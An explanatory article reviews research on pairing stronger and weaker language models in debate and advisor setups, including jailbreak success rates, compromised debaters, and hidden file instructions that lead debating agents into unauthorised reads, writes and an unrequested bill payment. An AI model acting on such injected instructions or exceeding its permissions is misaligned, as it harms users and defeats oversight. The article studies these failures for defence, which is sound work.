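# Can a stronger language model correct a weaker one under adversarial pressure?

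## What does it mean for a stronger model to correct a weaker one?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to the text it receives. Many products now run several of these models together, so that one writes a draft, another checks it, and a person sees only the result. The models often differ in ability, usually by design. A stronger model costs more and takes longer to answer, so developers give most of the work to a weaker, cheaper one and use the stronger one where mistakes matter most. They hope the stronger model will catch errors. They may also hope it will keep the weaker one working as intended when somebody tries to manipulate it, which is a separate ability and much harder to show.

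Anthropic sells an arrangement of this kind for its Claude models. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cheap "executor" model that carries out a whole task and consults a more expensive "advisor" model when it gets stuck. The advisor reads the work so far and sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Opus advising it. With Opus's advice, Haiku scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet working alone, but cost 85% less per task. Sonnet gained 2.7 points on a coding test with Opus as advisor, at 11.9% lower cost. Part of that saving may have come from turning off Sonnet's extended reasoning, which was on when it worked alone.

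Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the executor. It also suggests that developers instruct the executor to give the advice serious weight, but to adapt if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts the advice. If the executor's own evidence points the other way, it should raise the conflict with the advisor before changing course. Anthropic evidently had to balance the risk that the executor wastes good advice against the risk that it adopts the advisor's mistakes.

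The coding assistant from GitHub, the code-hosting company, can call a reviewer from a different developer's model family. GitHub reasons that a model checking its own work has the blind spots of its own training. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects, a Claude Sonnet agent with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus alone. GitHub (2026) later added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT. It chose these reviewers because they were different, regardless of which model was stronger. Both companies' figures measure success at ordinary tasks, without an attacker.

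### Capability, safety training and robustness

Here, the stronger of two models is the one that scores higher on the same tasks under the same conditions, and the difference between their scores is the capability gap. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested three models separately on samples of 100 questions. On MMLU, a broad exam, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The gap between the first two was 27 points. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, their gap was only 16.8 points, so the capability gap depends on the test as well as the pair of models.

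Scores like these measure capability, meaning what a model can do. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Robustness is whether the model still refuses them when someone attacks it. A common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

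A model can do well on two of these and fail the third. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is fairly capable. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, put it about eight months behind the best models in April 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it plain requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every one, so its safeguards would have seemed perfect if the testing had stopped there. But under three simple attacks it complied in 98 to 100% of cases, and its answers in biology, chemistry and coding stayed nearly as good as before.

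Comparisons between models need more care because the more robust model is sometimes also the more capable one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that an earlier DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while American reference models answered 8%. The best American model also led on almost every capability test, so this result cannot separate robustness from capability.

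Models of similar ability can differ in how well they resist attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that collected about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through instructions hidden in emails, web pages or code. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In data from an earlier competition, published in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a developer invests in them. Some early Llama models, from Meta, did poorly on capability tests but were comparatively hard to jailbreak.

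So a developer who adds a stronger partner gets higher scores, but has to test separately whether that partner refuses harmful requests and keeps refusing them under attack.

### Positions and forms of pressure

A stronger model's role partly determines what it can do for a weaker one. As a peer, it answers the same question as the weaker model, and each then reads the other's answer. As an adviser, it comments on the weaker model's work but leaves the final decision to the weaker model, as in Anthropic's product. As a debater, it argues for an answer before a weaker judge, a model or person that reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Wynn and colleagues trace this debate setup to research on how people might supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. The stronger model can also be the attacker, writing messages meant to mislead or jailbreak the weaker one.

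Adversarial pressure means any deliberate attempt to make a model answer wrongly or behave harmfully. The most familiar form is a harmful request, which a user may make openly, disguise as a jailbreak or hide in a document the model will read. Studies of such requests measure harmful behaviour by checking whether the model complied.

Another form is a partner that insists on a wrong answer. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) create this kind of compromised partner by giving one member of the group a plausible wrong answer and instructing it to defend that answer throughout. Researchers then measure how many correct answers the other members lose.

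Pressure can also come from a claim of status. When a message presents its author as an expert or as the more capable model, the receiver may defer to that label regardless of how good the argument is. In its suggested instructions, Anthropic tells the executor that the tool consults a stronger reviewer. That is true in Anthropic's product, but an attacker can make the same claim when it is false.

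### How a debate runs

Many experiments with peers use a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023).

1. In round 0, each model receives the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning.
2. The experimenter's program copies each answer into the prompts of the other models.
3. Each model reads those answers and writes a revised one of its own. This completes round 1, and the program can repeat the exchange and revision for further rounds.
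4. The group's final answer is the one the models have converged on or, if they still differ, the one that wins a majority vote.

In the notation of Wynn and colleagues, slightly simplified, model *i* produces its answer in round *t* from the question *q*, its own last answer *g*ᵢ(*t*−1), and the last answer *g*ⱼ(*t*−1) of every other model *j*. The procedure doesn't mark any answer as correct, so each model has to judge correctness from the text it receives.

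One of the problems that Du and colleagues print shows the process at work. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? The correct sum is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the opening round one copy of the model muddles its algebra and answers 225, while another gets 595. After reading the second solution, the first copy accepts that there are 140 rubies but wrongly takes 35 off the emeralds, and arrives at 560. Only after another exchange does it reach 595. (Du and colleagues call the separate answers "Round 1"; later papers call them round 0.)

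Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT. On 100 school arithmetic problems, a single copy got 77% right, a majority vote among three copies that never communicated got 81%, and debate got 85%. Each figure has a margin of about four points, so debate's advantage over the vote is uncertain there. The advantage was much clearer on bare calculations, such as sums and products of several numbers, where debate got 81.8% and the vote got 69.0%. The copies usually came to agree, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently affirmed. The researchers describe the models as rather "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback may be the reason.

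The same paper includes a small early trial of a mixed pair. On 20 arithmetic problems, Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two in debate solved 17. Comparing these scores doesn't show whether the three extra correct answers came from pairing two different models, because ChatGPT might have solved some of those problems simply by taking a second look.

### Counting corrections

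To settle such questions, researchers follow one model, the receiver, and compare its answers before and after it reads its partner's. Two rates describe what happened:

- Recovery is the share of the receiver's wrong answers that become right.
- Corruption is the share of its right answers that become wrong.

Recovery and corruption both happen without a stronger partner, because models change their answers when asked to revise. The control is therefore a uniform group, made only of copies of the receiver, that goes through the same rounds with the same prompts. Nilayam and colleagues ran one with three copies of the small model Qwen-7B on hard mathematics problems. After one exchange, recovery was 2.92% of the initially wrong answers and corruption was 2.06% of the initially right ones. Because Qwen-7B began with 58.7% right, each affected about 1.2% of all answers, and accuracy hardly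 changed.

The controlled gain is the receiver's change in accuracy in the mixed group minus its change in the uniform group:

controlled gain = (after − before, mixed group) − (after − before, uniform group)

An invented example makes the sum concrete. A receiver answers 100 questions, first alone and then after reading its partner.

| | Mixed group | Uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the exchange | 60 | 60 |
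| Wrong answers fixed | 10 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Right answers broken | 4 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Right after the exchange | 66 | 61 |
| Change | +6 | +1 |

In the mixed group, recovery is 25% and corruption is just under 7%. The total gain is 6 points, but one of those would probably have come from revision alone, so the controlled gain is 5 points.

The recovery rate applies to the receiver's wrong answers and the corruption rate to its right ones, so corruption matters more when the receiver is strong. Suppose the receiver had begun with 90 right answers instead of 60. The same 25% recovery rate would fix two or three of its ten errors, but the same corruption rate would break six of its right answers, leaving it worse than it started. An exchange that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, even if both have the same recovery and corruption rates.

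A positive controlled gain does not prove that the exchange was worth having. When Wynn and colleagues had three copies of Mistral-7B debate MMLU questions, the group's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 24.4%. Measured against a control like that, a mixed group could lose four points and still show a gain of about five, so it helps to look at the raw change as well. Nilayam and colleagues study what determines the size of the gain using the capability gap and reception, the share of cases in which a wrong receiver becomes right after reading a partner that began right.

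All of this concerns answers that a researcher can mark right or wrong. A partner could raise a receiver's mathematics score without changing its attack success rate.

Most of the marking relies on four tests:

- MATH consists of competition mathematics problems; "MATH-hard" is the 262 problems at the top two difficulty levels in a 500-problem selection from it.
- GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps and end in a number.
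- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more options per question.

The last three are now largely too easy for leading models. Dziemian and colleagues describe them as saturated, with scores above 90%, and in one NIST comparison seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro. The best and worst were less than five points apart, so there was hardly a stronger model to correct a weaker one. Scores on MATH-hard still vary widely, from 44% to about 80% among the models that Nilayam and colleagues tested, but several of those models are small or no longer recent. Experiments with a wide capability gap therefore tend to use models much weaker than today's best, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the best models.

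## Does a safer or stronger partner make a weaker model less harmful?

In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) ran an early test of whether one model can talk another out of a harmful answer. They concluded that debate can reduce toxic output when a "jailbroken or less capable" model debates one that is not jailbroken or is more capable. Their experiment supports the benefit of a non-jailbroken partner much better than the benefit of a more capable one, which developers could easily buy.

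### A harmful model beside a harmless one

The researchers took 100 opening messages from a public collection of attempts to provoke Anthropic's models, including a request for ways to take revenge without getting caught. They prompted some models to be harmless and others to be harmful, and left the rest neutral. The models then debated in pairs for two rounds. A classifier fine-tuned from a Llama model estimated the probability that each answer was offensive, so average scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

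The most informative runs used an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, which a developer had trained further on unfiltered conversations, weakening its safety training. With harmful instructions, it scored as follows:

| What the harmful model read while revising | Round 0 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own answer | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Answers from a second harmful copy | 0.619 | 0.519 and 0.532 (one per copy) |
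| Answers from a copy with harmless instructions | 0.621 | 0.435 |
| Answers from the safety-trained chat model with harmless instructions | 0.620 | 0.426 |

When the uncensored model was paired with the safety-trained model, its score fell by 0.194. Revision alone would probably have produced about half of that drop, because the score fell by 0.094 when the model reflected by itself and by about the same when it was paired with a harmful copy. The safety-trained partner therefore accounted for roughly 0.1. But a copy of the uncensored model, which was no more capable and had no more safety training, was almost as effective a partner once it had harmless instructions. The benefit seems to have come from reading a harmless answer, regardless of what kind of model wrote it.

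A safe partner didn't always help. The score for plain Llama-2-7b, which has no chat training and received no instruction either way, fell about as much by itself (from 0.552 to 0.405) as it did beside the safety-trained model (from 0.570 to 0.427).

The safety-trained model also got worse, from 0.279 to 0.358, while its harmful partner improved. It's unclear whether the harmful partner caused this, because the safety-trained model got worse by about as much beside plain Llama (0.270 to 0.356), and the researchers didn't test it revising alone. The average for the pair fell from 0.45 to 0.39, but a product that showed users the safety-trained model's answers would have become slightly more offensive.

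Only one pair was clearly unequal in ability. Text-curie-001, a small early OpenAI model, was given harmful instructions, and its score fell from 0.782 to 0.577 when it was paired with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more capable, had more safety training and had harmless instructions, and any of these could explain the improvement. The researchers also didn't test curie revising alone with harmful instructions. Curie may have been a poor test subject too, because its score rose from 0.438 to 0.601 with harmless instructions and no partner, and the researchers report that it couldn't follow the conversation.

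The OpenAI models' scores were erratic even before any debate. With harmless instructions, text-davinci-003 scored 0.405 in round 0 of its solo run, but 0.213 and 0.220 in round 0 of a debate. If a starting score can vary by 0.19, curie's improvement of 0.205 is weak evidence that a partner made it less harmful.

In the experiment's largest change, a neutral text-davinci-003 became more offensive when paired with a harmful copy of itself, its score rising from 0.198 to 0.671. The harmful copy's score also rose, from 0.672 to 0.826. Chern and colleagues conclude that harmless partners have more influence than harmful ones, which fits their Llama results but not this pair. The two copies were equally capable, so a partner can make another model far more offensive without being more capable than it.

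Offensiveness is also a poor measure of harm, because polite instructions for stealing card details could score better than a rude refusal. In one example from the paper, a model asked for help with committing a crime first lists several crimes and resources for them. After reading a harmless partner's refusal, it still agrees to help but adds a warning about jail and fines.

The classifier is also not very accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.75 on single messages. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are right with the share of offensive messages it catches, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers also used Perspective API, a common toxicity scorer, whose F1 score was only 0.475. By both measures, the harmful Llama improved more with a harmless partner than alone. On Perspective, though, the safety-trained partner hardly got worse. These models all date from 2023 or earlier,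 and today's models differ greatly from them in ability and safety training.

### Separating ability from safety training

A clean experiment would pair the same receiver with stronger and weaker partners, each with and without safety training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Ability is also a poor guide to safety, as in the UK AISI data. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that, among models from the same organisation, the correlation between ability and safety measures was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero.

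*Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of safety training. It uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a copy altered to refuse less. The two share an architecture and should be similar in ability. On 159 harmful requests, the original gave harmful answers 17.0% of the time and the altered copy 73.0%.

The researchers then arranged four models in a chain. The first drafts an answer, the second looks for errors, the third corrects them and the fourth gives the final answer. With the altered copy in every position, 54.7% of final answers were harmful. Replacing the last three copies with safety-trained models lowered the rate by only about 12 percentage points, to 42.8%. When all four models were safety-trained, it was 17.6%. The instructions may partly explain why the safer partners didn't help more. The second model was prompted to check things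 like method, algebra and units, and a dangerous answer can pass those checks.

The unsafe model's position made a large difference. In another arrangement, three models analysed the request separately and a fourth compared their analyses and decided. One unsafe analyst raised the harmful rate from 19.5% to between 22.6% and 27.0%. An unsafe decider with three safe analysts raised it to 52.8%. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between an unsafe analyst and an unsafe decider is too large to dismiss.

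Even a group with no unsafe member can do worse than one model. On StrongReject, a different set of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied 59.1% of the time alone, 81.7% in the chain and 86.7% in the other arrangement. The first set showed almost no such increase. The tests also differ in what they measure, which is compliance for StrongReject and the harmfulness of the answer for the first set.

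Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) varied ability by mixing different sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*. In groups of the smaller models, attacks succeeded more often after debate than against a single model answering once. The 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models together were occasionally safer than the larger model alone, which suggests that a weaker partner can sometimes help a stronger one. However, comparing sizes doesn't isolate the effect of ability, because the larger models were mostly safer to begin with.

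The same researchers grouped models from different families. Qwen2.5-7B was the best at mathematics, but Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on harmful prompts. Mixed groups usually ended up about as safe as their safest member, although in mathematics they usually finished below their strongest. In one exchange, Llama replaced an unsafe answer with a safe one after reading Qwen's reply, even though Qwen was less safe overall. A partner can evidently help if it safely answers a prompt that the receiver gets wrong.

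That is encouraging for developers who mix models, but the evidence is thin. The main test had 37 prompts, so each prompt moved the result by 2.7 percentage points. One model in the group also chose the final answer, so Yang and colleagues measured the group's safety rather than how much each receiver changed.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, followed individual models on 400 harmful prompts and compared debate with a useful control, in which each model revised its own answers over the same number of rounds. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers 48.5% of the time when revising alone and 37.2% in a mixed group. Phi-3.5-mini went from 31.0% to 27.9%. Llama-3.2-3B, the safest of the three, did slightly worse in the group, at 21.3% against 19.1%. (These rates cover all three rounds, including the first answers, so they understate the improvement by the end.)

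A model gave only slightly fewer unsafe answers with a very safe partner than with much less safe ones. In a group with Gemma and Qwen models, each unsafe more than 40% of the time alone, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 gave unsafe answers 40.1% of the time. With Grok-3-mini and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as partners, its rate was 37.0%, although GPT-OSS was unsafe only 1.3% of the time alone. GPT-OSS tended to answer dangerous questions with only a brief refusal, which gave the other models little to learn from.

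The partner may not need to be strong. Asad and colleagues also tried debates with an extra model that only asked probing questions. When they used a 3-billion-parameter Llama for this role instead of the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the unsafe rate still fell over three rounds, from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen. R1's rate fell less, from 66.8% to 57.9%, and the small Llama tended to lose track of the discussion in later rounds.

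The receiver needs to be able to use what it reads. The share of unsafe answers rose from 33.8% to 38.8% for a version of Llama without instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Like curie in the earlier experiment, this version had trouble using what it read.

Larger models improved during debate too. In a group of three, Grok-4's unsafe rate fell from 5.5% to 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.0% to 1.3%, and full-size DeepSeek R1's from 28.3% to 2.5%. These results were not compared with the same models revising alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from their partners.

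Developers can also train a partner for this work. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), from researchers at Meta, describes training two models together, one of which gives feedback on the safety of the other's answers. Unsafe answers on a test of jailbreaks fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. Needless refusals on another test also fell, from 45.3% to 9.9%, so the safety gain did not come from refusing everything. Because the two models were trained together, the improvement can't be credited to the feedback model alone. Still, these gains are much larger than most of those from pairing existing models.

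A peer's messages can change how a model behaves as well as what it answers. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers gave each team of AI agents one scripted message from a peer. An admission of cheating could raise cheating among the others, and one honest agent could lower it. Agents that had already decided what to do were unaffected. If that holds more widely, a good partner has to send its message before the other model decides. In a standard debate, however, each model commits to an answer before it reads anyone else's.

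### Answers and actions under attack

Many products let models read files, send emails or make payments, so a bad decision can do damage even if the model writes nothing offensive. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debate under attack and counted both wrong answers and unauthorised actions. Five instances of GPT-4o debated for one round. A sixth, the orchestrator, handed out the task, read the final responses and decided what to do. Because all six were the same model, the experiment tests the debate procedure but doesn't directly test the effect of a stronger partner.

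The researchers divided each attack's success rate against the debate by its success rate against a single GPT-4o. A ratio below 1 means that debate helped.

For jailbreaks that sought harmful answers, the ratio was 0.88. Only 2.38% of attacks on the debate succeeded, which implies about 2.7% for the single model. With 100 requests in the test, that difference amounts to a handful of answers at most, which is too little evidence to conclude that debate made GPT-4o less harmful.

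Debate did better against false documents, with a ratio of 0.74. The attack still turned 60% of correct answers wrong, compared with a little over 80% for the single model. Some of that advantage probably came from better information, because two of the five debaters had clean document collections, while the single model had only a corrupted one.

One case that Liu and colleagues describe supports this reading. Three debaters named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize, and two named the right one. None of them changed their answer during the debate. The orchestrator then chose the minority's answer because it found the sources for the other name unreliable. The system reached the right answer through separate sources and a careful final decision, and the exchange between debaters made no visible contribution.

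Debate led to more unauthorised actions than a single model did in tasks that involved a calendar, email, files or a bank account. When a malicious instruction hidden in a file called for an unauthorised read, unauthorised actions occurred in 96% of debates, about 1.9 times the single-model rate. When the instruction called for an unauthorised write, meaning a change to a file or an outside action such as a payment, they occurred in 79% of debates, about 1.2 times the single-model rate.

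Much of the increase in reads may come from having more models, since each one adds a chance of failure. A run counts as a failure if even one model reads a file it shouldn't, and the single model did so about half the time. If five models each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, at least one would in 97% of runs, though the five aren't actually independent.

Persuasion between models can also do harm. In one banking task, the user asked only for a change of address, but a hidden instruction led the models to open an unrelated bill for 98.70. GPT-4o working alone read the bill and changed only the address. When five models debated, two at first recommended paying the bill. After one round all five did, including one that had said the task was only to update the address, and the orchestrator sent the money.

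Some unauthorised actions in the test are less serious. In two other runs, the orchestrator answered a question about films correctly and then saved its answer or analysis to a file that nobody had requested. Both count as unauthorised writes. The rates therefore measure how often the system exceeded its permissions, though only some of those cases would hurt anyone.

The researchers also instructed three of the five debaters to argue for the same wrong answer. The system then got 28.30% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack wrong. But only 3.26% of the honest debaters that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

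Both figures can be true because the orchestrator gives the final answer, and it can side with the attackers even if the honest models don't. Attackers can win by making the honest models less confident. On a question about the highest-grossing film, for example, both honest debaters began with the correct answer, *Avatar*, while the three compromised ones insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. After the exchange, the honest models didn't adopt that answer, but they called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then had three firm reports for the wrong film and none for the right one, and it chose the wrong film, citing the majority.

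More capable models resisted this attack better. The attack turned 6.90% of previously correct final answers wrong when GPT-5 filled every position, and 3.28% when GPT-6 Astra did. The researchers replaced all the models at once, so these results don't show how one stronger model would affect a group of weaker ones. Its position would probably matter a great deal, because when the researchers compromised the orchestrator, every previously correct answer turned wrong, whatever the debaters had concluded.

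Greater ability can even make a model more dangerous when it acts on harmful instructions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that larger computer-use models tended to complete more harmful tasks, apparently because they were better at completing tasks in general. Attacks on safety-trained models consistently succeeded more often in multi-agent systems than when the same models worked alone. A stronger partner that makes the team more competent may therefore make it more dangerous, unless something else causes the team to refuse.

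*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe by itself, so testing each model separately would not reveal all of the risks.

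## How much of a stronger partner's ability reaches the weaker model?

Safety experiments rarely separate a partner's ability from its safety training, but researchers can study ability by itself using mathematics problems. Nilayam and colleagues used such problems to measure how much of a partner's accuracy a receiver picks up in debate. Like most researchers on this question, they scored correct answers and did not measure harmful behaviour.

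Each mixed group had two copies of the receiver and one partner, and debated for four rounds. The researchers also ran two uniform groups, the usual control group of three receivers and a group of three partners to measure the partner's accuracy on the same questions. The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between these two uniform groups before any exchange. Reception is how often a receiver with a wrong answer switched to the right one after one exchange with a partner whose initial answer was right. In other groups, the researchers told the partner to mislead the receivers, which is a separate danger from an honest partner's mistakes.

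The nine combinations gave these results after one exchange, with gaps and gains in percentage points:

| Receiver | Partner | Test | Gap | Reception | Controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | MATH-hard | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemini-Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH-hard | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-Flash | MATH-hard | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 |
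| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |

The average controlled gain was 9.6 points with a stronger partner and 0.5 points with a weaker one. All six receivers gained from a stronger partner. Nearly all of the benefit came from fixing wrong answers. Across the nine combinations, recovery averaged 20.4 points higher in the mixed groups than in the uniform groups, while corruption hardly differed.

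Neither the ability gap nor the receiver's room for improvement predicted well how often the receiver adopted its partner's right answers. Llama-1B's partner was 23 points better, but Llama-1B adopted only 18% of the partner's right answers, so it gained just 5 points. GPT-4.1 gained almost as much from partners that were only about 4 points better, because it adopted 83%. When the partner was also wrong, receivers fixed only 2% to 14% of their errors, so a second look alone doesn't explain most of the corrections they made when the partner was right.

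It's unclear why more of the stronger partner's ability doesn't reach the weaker model. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes similar resistance in models given outside feedback on their answers. It ruled out several explanations, including the models' confidence and their familiarity with the data, but didn't find the cause.

The weaker model usually gained more of its partner's ability with further rounds of debate. At its best point, Llama-70B had closed 77% of the gap with its stronger partner, Llama-8B 91% and Qwen-72B 99%, but Llama-1B only 25%. These figures are raw improvements, without the uniform group's change subtracted.

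### Gap times reception

Nilayam and colleagues found that one formula closely describes all nine gains:

controlled gain ≈ 0.60 + 1.088 × positive gap × reception

The positive gap is the capability gap, or zero if the partner is weaker. For Qwen-72B, 14.7 × 0.63 is about 9.3, so the formula gives a gain of 10.7 points, compared with a measured gain of 11.1. The formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation among the nine gains (R² = 0.995), while the gap alone accounts for 77.6% and reception alone for 14.6%.

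The constant of 0.60 follows from the averages across the nine combinations, because a fitted line of this kind always passes through the averages. The average gain is 6.55 points and the average product of gap and reception is 5.47, so the constant is 6.55 − 1.088 × 5.47 = 0.60.

The researchers then kept these numbers fixed and tested the formula on Qwen-7B with two partners, neither of which had been its partner in the original nine combinations. To predict the gain with each partner, they used the reception they had measured with the other:

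- With GPT-OSS-120B: 0.60 + 1.088 × 21.50 × 0.6216 = 15.14
- With Gemma-3-12B: 0.60 + 1.088 × 9.12 × 0.6035 = 6.59

| Qwen-7B's partner | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 9.12 | 21.50 |
| Reception | 62.16% | 60.35% |
| Predicted gain | 6.59 | 15.14 |
| Measured gain | 7.89 | 16.92 |
| Recovery | 25.26% | 42.94% |
| Corruption | 4.72% | 2.21% |

The predictions were 1.3 and 1.8 points too low, larger errors than for any of the original nine. They still matched the main pattern, in which a little over twice the gap brought a little over twice the gain. Qwen-7B adopted about the same share of right answers from both partners, but GPT-OSS supplied more of them. GPT-OSS was right while Qwen-7B was wrong in 25.2% of all cases, compared with 16.5% for Gemma. By the last round, Qwen-7B paired with GPT-OSS got 79.2% right, close to the 80.2% that GPT-OSS got at first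 by itself.

### How much of the fit is arithmetic?

Nilayam and colleagues object that their own formula fits partly because of how its terms are defined. Reception and gain count the same corrected answers. If a partner correctly answers every question that the receiver does, and others too, the gap is exactly the share of questions that only the partner gets right. Multiplying that gap by reception gives the share of answers that the receiver fixed after seeing a right one, which is bound to be most of the gain.

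Llama-70B and GPT-OSS come close to this. In 38.1% of cases only the partner started with the right answer, and in 2.0% only the receiver did. If the receiver takes up 71% of the partner's 38.1 points, it gains 27 points, and the measured gain was 28.2. The formula fits this pair well mostly because the predicted and measured gains count the same cases.

The test with Qwen-7B partly answers the objection, because each prediction used a reception rate from a different group, so the same corrected answers weren't on both sides of the formula. But reception was almost the same with both partners, so the test shows that the gain grows with the gap and gives little evidence about what happens when reception changes. The similarity in reception is also uncertain, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points lower to 10 points higher.

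The evidence that reception matters depends heavily on Llama-1B, the one receiver with a large gap and a small gain. The researchers ran that combination once, on 100 questions, and its reception rate comes from only 56 cases. Without it, the gap alone fits the remaining eight gains almost as well as the full formula does (R² = 0.9925, compared with 0.9951). A line fitted to the gap in those eight cases would also have predicted gains of about 7.7 and 17.0 points for Qwen-7B, which are closer to the actual gains than the full formula's predictions.

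The full formula also fits better than the gap-only line when Qwen-7B is partnered with the larger Qwen-72B. The gap was 7.1 points, reception 52.2% and the gain 3.4 points, while the full formula gives a gain of 4.6 points and the gap-only line 6.1. Reception almost certainly matters to some extent, since a receiver that ignores its partner can't learn from it. It is much less certain that gain is proportional to gap times reception, and the pattern for stronger partners has so far been tested only on mathematics.

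### A weaker partner with useful answers

Nilayam and colleagues also tested a partner weaker than the receiver on MuSiQue, a set of open-ended questions that require combining several facts. The receiver was Gemma-3-12B, and its partner, Qwen-7B, was 10.78 points less accurate. When Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma adopted Qwen's answer 62.5% of the time. When both were wrong, Gemma switched to the right answer only 4.9% of the time.

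Despite this high reception, the controlled gain was 1.17 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +5.0. Qwen's presence raised recovery by 9.67 points but also raised corruption by 9.25 points. Gemma began with slightly under half of its answers right, so Qwen's presence fixed about 5 more answers per 100 and broke about 4 more.

A gap hides these two flows. It is the share of questions that only the partner gets right minus the share that only the receiver gets right. The exchange depends on both:

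net change ≈ (only partner right × share taken up) − (only receiver right × share given up)

On MuSiQue, Qwen alone was right in 10.7% of cases, and Gemma adopted 62.5% of those answers, a gain of 6.7 points. Gemma alone was right in 21.8% of cases and abandoned its answer in 23.7% of them, a loss of 5.2 points. Gemma had a net gain of 1.5 points because it adopted Qwen's right answers more readily than it abandoned its own. If it had done both at the same 62.5% rate, it would have had a net loss of about 7 points.

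This was a single run with one pair of models, and it included only 64 cases in which Qwen had the right answer and Gemma didn't. But it shows that a high reception rate isn't enough reason to recommend a partner, since the receiver may accept bad answers nearly as readily as good ones.

### When both models make the same mistakes

A stronger partner can correct the weaker model only on questions that the partner gets right and the weaker model gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the weaker model misses 10 and the partner misses 5. If the weaker model also misses all 5 of the questions the partner misses, the partner can help with only 5 of the weaker model's 10 errors. If their errors are independent, they will both miss an average of only 0.5 questions, so the partner can help with an average of 9.5 of the 10.

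When two models make different errors, the weaker one can gain more than the gap between them. GPT-4.1 scored only 3.5 points below Gemini-Flash, but Gemini alone was right in 9.2% of cases and GPT-4.1 alone in 6.5%. GPT-4.1 adopted 83% of the answers only Gemini had right and abandoned 24% of those only it had right, for a gain of 4.8 points. Qwen-72B was right where Qwen-7B was wrong in only about 11.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Gemma. Qwen-72B's lead over Qwen-7B was a little smaller than Gemma's, but models from the same family may also share more errors.

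Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA. It compares how often two models choose the same option with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

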